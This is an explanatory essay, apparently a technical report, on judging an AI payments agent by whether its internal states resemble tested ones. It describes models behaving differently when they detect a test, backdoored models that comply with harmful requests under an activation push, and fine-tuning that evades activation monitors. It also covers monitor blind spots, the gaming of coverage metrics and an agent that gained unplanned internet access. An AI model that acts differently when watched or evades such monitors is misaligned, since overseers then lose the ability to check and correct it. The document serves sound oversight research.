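The ordinary probe had learned the format and almost nothing else. Rewriting requests in an academic tone, without the rigid template, barely affected it. The second probe looks much better, but its held-out prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts. The conversational "tests" were opening lines from a collection of dialogues, which the probe may simply have learned to recognise.

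Devbunova's result casts doubt on earlier evidence that relied on a single contrast, but it doesn't show that models can't distinguish tests from real use. Nayan and colleagues rewrote questions, which cut one model's accuracy at sorting them from 57.5% to 33.8%. A probe trained on the original wording still had an AUROC of at least 98% on rewritten held-out questions. Wording alone can't explain that score, but the probe could have used the questions' content, which the rewriting was meant to preserve.

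The accounts company can also control for content, because it has real payments to replay. It could run 300 past invoices twice each, once in the test environment and once in a copy of the production environment with the payment tool disconnected. The two runs would share the payee, the amount and the wording, so a classifier could separate them only by using a difference between the environments. If its score fell to chance after the company removed a telltale file path, the classifier had been relying on that path. Later tool results could make the two runs diverge, so the cleanest comparison is right after the agent first reads the invoice.

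### Changing the direction

Researchers can use matched prompts to show that a model's activations differ between tests and real use, but not that the model acts on the difference. To check that, they steer the model both ways along the direction that separates the two and see whether its behaviour changes. They also need to steer it by the same amount in random directions, because any large disturbance can change what a model does.

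Nayan and colleagues steered three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along this direction. This raised or lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, and random directions reproduced none of the effect. Steering a single layer in three other models barely changed their ability to sort transcripts. A company that steered only one layer and saw no change could therefore wrongly conclude that the direction didn't matter.

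The direction of the effect varies between experiments. In that experiment, pushing the model towards "evaluation" made it comply with more harmful requests. Other work found the reverse. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that suppressing the model's internal signs of being tested made it cooperate more with misuse, with limited effects on deception and power-seeking. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about Apollo Research's work, Hobbhahn (2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when the model's awareness of being tested was removed and decreased when it was injected. The company would so have to measure the effect in its own agent.

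A direction can also influence what a model writes without predicting it. Heidari and colleagues found almost no correlation between their probe's scores and the models' remarks about being tested. In most models, the correlation was no stronger than for a random direction. Yet adding the probe's direction to the models' internal states raised the judge's rating of those remarks by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale. Steering can push a state further along the direction than it would ever go in normal use, so this result is evidence only of what the direction can do under steering.

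Prompting often changes a model's behavior more than steering does. Nguyen and colleagues instructed their model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Adding a sentence to the prompt that suggested deployment recovered 83% of the lost accuracy, while steering with the evaluation probe recovered less than 5%. Steering with an unrelated feature, one for Japanese emoticons, recovered about 21%, which shows why such comparisons need unrelated directions as controls.

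The direction may mean "someone will grade this" rather than "test". If so, some real payments could show the direction too, such as those in an account that the agent has been told an auditor will review. In reasoning published by OpenAI, a model referred to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment" and used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably. The company could add a notice of review to a few replayed invoices and check whether the direction appears.

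### Separating marked and unmarked tests

If the gap remains after these controls, the company can use it in defining the inspected region. A real payment would then count as covered only if a nearby inspected state had a similar classifier score. If every inspected state fell on the test side and every real payment on the real-use side, coverage would be 0%, no matter how similar the invoices were.

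More likely, the agent recognises some tests and not others. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was, and that removing instructions about the model's own thinking from the system prompt eliminated it even in capable models. Suppose the agent recognised 43% of the 600 episodes and treated the other 342 as real. If it failed none of those 342, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.9%, compared with 0.5% for all 600. *Evaluation Awareness* applies the same reasoning to Mythos Preview and treats the roughly 71% of audit scenarios without internal signs of awareness as the more reliable evidence.

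This works only if the company can tell the two groups apart, and the available tools do that poorly for single episodes. The unmarked episodes may also differ in kind from the marked ones. If the agent recognised all the elaborate fraud tests and believed only the routine invoices were real work, the 342 episodes would not show how it handles a fraudulent invoice when it thinks the money is real.

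## What follows from a state being inside or outside

If the model's state while handling a payment is inside the inspected region, someone at the accounts company will want to let the payment through, reasoning that the evidence from testing applies. They will want a person to look first if the state is outside. Both decisions need a further argument, because being inside or outside the region shows only how close a state is to the inspected ones.

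### From a nearby state to the same action

Letting a familiar payment through assumes that nearby states lead to similar actions. Let g(s) be how strongly the model prefers paying to holding from state s, measured in log-odds, so that g = 3 means a 95% chance of paying. If the model is smooth enough, there is a constant L such that

|g(s) − g(s′)| ≤ L ‖s − s′‖

The model then still prefers paying at every state less than g(s)/L from s. With g(s) = 3 and L = 1, that distance is 3. But if a state consists of 8,000 independent numbers, balls around inspected states need a radius of about 126 to cover most new payments, so the guarantee holds only very close to the centre of each ball.

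Most neighbours will probably lead to the same action, because the difference between two states usually spreads over thousands of directions that barely affect the decision. Suppose only one direction matters, the log-odds change by 1 for each unit along it, and reversing the decision takes a move of 3. A random difference of length 126 typically moves the state about 126/√8,000 = 1.4 along that direction, and about 1.7% of random differences move it far enough to reverse the decision. A difference entirely along that direction would reverse the decision at a length of 3, which is 2.4% of the radius.

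*When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2026) describes three small open models altered so that a small push to their internal states in one direction would make them more likely to comply with harmful requests. Without the push, the altered models refused such requests at least as often as the originals, and a probe on the models' activations gave both versions almost identical scores. The researchers then pushed the states in one middle layer along that direction by 6% of their average size. This raised the altered Gemma model's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 96%, while a push of the same size in a random direction left it at 0%. The original Gemma model stayed at 0% when its states were pushed along the same direction as the altered model's.

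Such a push, like one along the direction that marks tests, would almost never change whether a state is inside a region of balls. In the example with 8,000 numbers, it would typically increase the distance between two states from 126 to 126.1.

The experiment proves that such models can exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. Jiang and colleagues ran the same checks on four released models with safety training and found no large effect. The clearest effect was in Qwen2.5-7B, which complied with 16 of 60 requests after the push, compared with 8 after a random push. Real inputs may also never move a state in the harmful direction, but the researchers tried an automated search for harmful prompts on one architecture, and it succeeded on 13 of 25 requests with the altered model and 4 of 25 with the original.

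The company can test its region by changing one fact in episodes it has inspected. For example, it could take 200 episodes that ended in a payment, withdraw the manager's approval in each, and rerun them. Suppose the agent now holds back 180 of the payments, but in 60 of those cases the new state is still within the radius of the original one. The region then misses a third of the changes that reversed the decision. The company could try a smaller radius or another layer. It could also repeat the test with a harmless change, such as a different invoice date, to check that the region doesn't exclude everything.

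Even when the decision to pay is the same, the agent can take a different payee or amount from earlier text as it writes the rest of the call. The company could require the states at the tokens before the call, the payee and the amount to each be inside their own region. If each region covered 93% of payments, between 79% and 93% of payments would be inside all three, depending on how many of the same payments fell outside more than one region.

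### Changed behaviour, unchanged activations

The case is more awkward when the supplier updates the model. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) studied whether activations reveal that someone has removed or weakened a model's safety training. It measured, in standard deviations, how far apart the activations for harmful and harmless requests were in the middle layers of 14 model configurations.

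When each model was classified using thresholds set on the other 13, the method got 10 of the 14 right (71%). Compliance tended to fall as separation rose, but the correlation was only moderate (−0.55). The measurements were also uncertain, with a median 95% interval 3.4 standard deviations wide, and 62% of the intervals included the threshold for passing.

Messenger also reports a blind spot. One model fine-tuned to drop its refusals had a compliance rate of 97%, compared with 57% for the original, but its separation was 5.45, close to the original's 5.67. Its separation stayed well above the passing threshold in every layer from 20% to 90% of the way up. The fine-tuning may have changed only how the last layers turn a state into words, though Messenger didn't verify this.

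After an update, a company can't keep its old verdicts just because the new model's states look like the old ones. It has to rerun the inspected episodes and check the new actions. Where an action has changed, someone has to reread the episode.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection is based on the working assumption that an unfamiliar state is suspicious. An evaluator fits a model to the activations from trusted cases and flags new cases that depart too far from it. Any of the density methods could measure how far a new case departs.

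*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested this on versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Like the earlier Alice and Bob models, these answered correctly or followed an unreliable rule depending on the name in the prompt. With only two names, a detector could succeed just by checking whether "Alice" was missing, so the new study used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted set had easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, while the test set had hard questions with the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve of the Bob-like names.

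Most detectors used only the trusted set before testing, but one, quantum entropy, also used the unlabelled test cases. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the tasks.

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 81.6% | 74.1% |
| Local outlier factor | 84.6% | 76.2% |
| Quantum entropy | 93.6% | 79.1% |

Local outlier factor compares how crowded the space is around a new state with how crowded it is around that state's neighbours.

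The averages combine very uneven results. On Llama, detectors averaged between 89% and 97% on five kinds of arithmetic, but 49% on questions about city populations and 53% on judging sentiment, which is no better than chance. Llama had learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name on both of those tasks, so there was a difference to detect. On Mistral, the population questions averaged 91%. Success on one model is therefore weak evidence of success on another, even for the same task.

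Using several activation-based detectors may not help much either. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those of local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those of a detector that counted sparse autoencoder features absent from the trusted set. If the accounts company's density score and feature count are this closely related, agreement between them adds little evidence.

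The detectors also flagged different processing whether or not it changed the answer. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, the AUROC was 82.8% when the reliable and unreliable rules gave the same answer and 79.0% when they gave different ones. A payment that came from a state outside the inspected region may likewise be correct, only produced in an unfamiliar way.

These scores come from comparing hard questions with other hard questions. A threshold set on the easy, trusted questions might flag most hard questions of both kinds, and an AUROC wouldn't show that. The company would have the same problem if its test invoices were simpler than its real ones.

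### Whether trusted cases explain the output

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* compares cases by their losses rather than their activations. It makes many slightly altered copies of the model's weights and measures how each change affects the loss on different cases. The loss is high when a copy assigns a low probability to the original output. If two outputs depend on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together.

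Suppose three copies give these losses:

| Case | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Correlation with the trusted invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted invoice | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | |
| Payment A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Payment B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |

The changes affect payment A and the trusted invoice in the same way, so the trusted invoice helps explain payment A but not payment B. The basic score is the average correlation with all the trusted cases, and a low average is a reason to flag the output.

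The researchers tested the method mainly on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model switch to planted behaviour. On image classifiers, its average effectiveness rating over 25 combinations of attack and dataset was 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing method. The rating runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a method stops attacks without losing accuracy on clean images.

In one language model, the trigger was a biography that implied the user was a software engineer. Functional attribution had an AUROC of 98.2%, compared with 76.1% for the best of four activation-based methods and 55.4% for Mahalanobis distance. An accounts agent that treated one type of customer differently would be a similar case.

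Planted backdoors may be easier to separate from normal behaviour than ordinary mistakes. An agent that pays an invoice twice probably uses the same mechanisms both times, so the trusted payments would explain the second payment very well. The method also needs trusted cases with sound mechanisms as well as sound outputs, and someone reading transcripts can't fully check the mechanisms. It tolerates a few errors, since performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted cases contained the trigger, which would be 30 of the company's 600 inspected episodes.

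Each functional attribution check requires many runs of the model instead of one. The researchers suggest picking out candidates with an activation monitor, which needs little compute, and then examining them with functional attribution.

### What a 5% false-alarm rate costs

A detector also needs a threshold, and one option in the functional attribution paper is the score that flags 5% of trusted cases. If the same rate held in real use, 5,000 payments and deletions would produce 250 false alarms, which would take 62.5 hours to review at 15 minutes each.

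Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many mistakes the reviews catch. Suppose 10 of the 5,000 actions are wrong. The table converts published AUROCs into rough catch rates, assuming the scores of correct and incorrect actions follow bell curves of equal width.

| Detector | AUROC | Wrong actions caught, of 10 | Reviews per wrong action caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 0.5 | 500 |
| Local outlier factor, Llama | 76.2% | 2.6 | 97 |
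| Local outlier factor, Mistral | 84.6% | 4.2 | 60 |
| Functional attribution, biography trigger | 98.2% | 9.1 | 28 |

All four rows of the table involve about 250 reviews. At this threshold, the detector with an AUROC of 84.6% misses more than half of the wrong actions. Even the best detector sends reviewers 27 correct actions for every wrong one, and someone who has just approved 27 payments in a row may not read the next one carefully.

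The 5% rate also applies only to cases like the trusted ones. If real use differed from testing and coverage were 80%, the company would have 1,000 actions to review.

A second monitor could reduce the burden if it made different mistakes. *Activation Monitoring*, an earlier comparison of activation probes with classifiers that read text, found that their errors were uncorrelated. Suppose the company had two independent monitors, each with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 60% chance of catching a wrong action. Reviewing only the actions that both flag would cut the false alarms from 250 to about 12 but catch only 36% of the wrong actions. Reviewing every action that either flags would catch 84%, with nearly 490 false alarms. The probes in that comparison looked for known kinds of harmful content, so a familiarity score might not be as independent of a text monitor as they were.

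### Choosing what to test next

Deciding which tests to write is the least demanding use of the measure. It only requires uncovered actions to be more informative, on average, than actions chosen at random. If the region is badly drawn, the company loses a few days on unnecessary tests.

Suppose 350 of the 5,000 actions are outside the region. A person finds among them 140 credit notes, 90 foreign salary payments and 120 actions with nothing obvious in common. The company writes tests for the credit notes and salaries, and someone reads the results. If the new inspected states are close enough to cover both groups, coverage rises from 93% to 97.6%, and the company has learned how its agent handles two kinds of payment it had never examined.

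The company should still test some familiar actions, because the agent can make mistakes there too. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog describes a way to find failures without measuring familiarity. Reasoning models look for signs in users' reactions that a response didn't help them, even when the users haven't noticed a problem. The company could do the same with suppliers' emails. If it traced a complaint about a duplicate payment to a state inside the region, it would know to check the inspected episodes near that state.

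### Sending a payment to a person

The measure has to meet a higher standard if it is used to hold individual payments, because the score must be right about each payment and ready before the money leaves. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes an incident in September 2026 in which one of OpenAI's research agents got limited internet access. The monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours, which would be far too late to stop a payment.

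Developers already use low-compute checks on activations to decide what to examine more closely. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes internal monitoring that starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and then human response. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes similar systems at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where probes pass conversations that may involve misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, to a language model. A familiarity score could be another first stage, for problems that nobody has trained a probe to recognise.

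The reviewer needs to know how a payment flagged as "unfamiliar" differs from those already inspected, so the company could show it beside the three closest inspected episodes. The reviewer might then see, for example, that all three were ordinary invoices while this one is a credit note. If the state behind each reviewed payment is then counted as inspected, the number of reviews should fall over time. If the 350 uncovered actions belonged to 50 kinds, and one review covered a whole kind, the company would need only 50 reviews. That saving depends on nearby states leading to similar actions, so the company should keep reviewing a few payments of each kind.

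Holding extra payments for review is much safer than using the score to remove an existing check. If people already approve every payment above £10,000, the company could add reviews for unfamiliar payments below that amount. If a fraudulent payment still got through, the company would be no worse off than before. If it instead let familiar payments above £10,000 go through automatically, a well-forged invoice would bypass the one check that might have stopped it.

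### Evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a written, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls such arguments an aspiration and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞, a model can move to the next stage only after a review of both the model and its safeguards. The evidence for such a review could include a coverage figure.

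This is the most demanding use, because the size of the figure matters and readers may have no way to check it. The company's earlier limit on failures, 7.5%, assumed that test evidence applied to every covered action. Let v be the share of covered actions to which it really does apply. If the company knows nothing about the rest, the limit becomes

failure rate ≤ C × v × r + (1 − C × v)

With coverage C = 93% and a failure rate r of at most 0.5%, the limit rises from 7.5% to 9.3% if v = 98%, and to 16.7% if v = 90%. The experiment of withdrawing approvals can show where v is too low, but it can't give a reliable value of v for all real payments, because the company chose which facts to change.

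The figure is more useful for challenging a safety case. If the company argues that its tests were representative, but the region covers a far smaller share of real payments than of held-back test states, the company has to explain the difference or run more tests. Similar coverage of both would be consistent with the company's claim, but a region that misses the differences that matter could also produce that result.

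### When the figure becomes a target

Once a release depends on reaching, say, 95% coverage, the people responsible have a reason to look for the way that takes the least work, such as adding easy tests. Suppose that all 5,000 actions are payments and that the 4,650 covered ones average £1,000. Of the 350 uncovered payments, 250 are subscription renewals averaging £200, and the other 100 are large, varied payments averaging £69,500.

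A few tests of renewals could raise coverage from 93% to 98%. Covering the other 100 payments might take dozens of difficult tests and add only 2 percentage points. A team that stopped after the renewals would meet its target but raise the share of money in covered payments only from 39.9% to 40.3%.

Widening the tolerance takes even less work, because it requires no new tests. The company can show how much this contributes by recalculating each new figure with the old region's settings. Suppose coverage rises from 80% to 93% between two releases, but would have been 84% on the same payments with the new tests and the old tolerance. The new tests then account for 4 points of the rise and the wider tolerance for the other 9. The company should also measure both releases on the same set of real payments, since a month with more routine invoices could raise the figure by itself.

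Pressure to raise the coverage score could also change the model itself, because developers can train models so that activation-based detectors miss what they were built to detect. The company should therefore keep the score out of training and continue to read a random sample of payments from both inside and outside the region. If coverage rises while the failure rate in that sample stays the same, the extra coverage hasn't made the payments safer.
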